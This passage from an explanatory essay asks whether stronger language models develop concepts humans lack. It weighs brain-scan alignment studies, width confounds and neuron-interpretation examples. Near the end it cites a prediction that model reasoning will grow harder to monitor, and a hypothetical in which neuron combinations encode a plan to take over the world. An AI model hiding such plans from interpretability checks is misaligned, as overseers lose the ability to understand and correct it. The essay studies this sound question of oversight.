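If models developed more foreign concepts as they improved, their representations might resemble human brain activity less. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies from 2023 to 2025. In most of these, people read, listened to or watched something while a scanner recorded their brain activity, and a model processed the same material. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the model's vectors to the recordings and tested how well it predicted them.

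Several studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better. Antonello and colleagues, for example, found that the improvement was proportional to the logarithm of model size, so each doubling added about the same amount. But larger models usually have wider vectors, which give a linear map more numbers to work with. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width. Once they accounted for width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Correcting for width similarly weakened the trend between CKA scores and capability.

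Another study in the review, by Hosseini and colleagues, found that models trained on 100 million words already predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training improved their predictions of text but not of brain activity. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that similarity tends to increase with scale, though scale alone can't explain it. Given the results on width, the evidence for this increase seems weaker than they suggest.

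Even a reliable increase in the score would not rule out concepts that people lack. The score measures how well the model's vectors predict brain activity, so a high score means that the vectors contain information about what the scanner recorded. It would not fall if a stronger model also had concepts that no person has. Predicting the model's vectors from brain activity would be a more relevant test, although brain scans are too coarse to capture most of what a person understands.

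### Whether foreign concepts appear at some level

None of these studies identifies a level of capability beyond which people find models harder to read. The OpenAI scores fell with size, but all the models scored were weaker than their reader. The neuron counts rose with size in every dense family, with no sign of a sudden change, but they measure only quantity. Most of the studies rank models by parameters instead of ability, and none compares models below human level with models above it in the same field. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor, but his prediction concerns the reasoning that models write out.

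Failing to understand a neuron is weak evidence that its concept is foreign to people. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier language model that responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters and to some Bengali text. The strings were encoded web addresses that contained words with "pr" when decoded, and the Bengali also contained such words when translated. Someone who couldn't decode or translate the text could easily have thought the neuron represented something alien.

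A concept can also be familiar without having a name. OpenAI warned in 2023 that some neurons might represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the righteousness people feel when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. English has no single word for this feeling, but the description is easy to understand. Neurons for such feelings and social cues were among the most common that Cammarata found.

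A model whose neurons all have sensible labels could still use concepts foreign to people by combining familiar ones. Nanda makes a related point in Hindustan Times with a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 14,000 neurons for a token, which makes about 98 million pairs, and the largest needs 286,000, which makes about 41 billion. Most pairs will mean nothing in particular, but people can't check them all, and a concept that depends on hundreds of neurons at once would be even harder to find.
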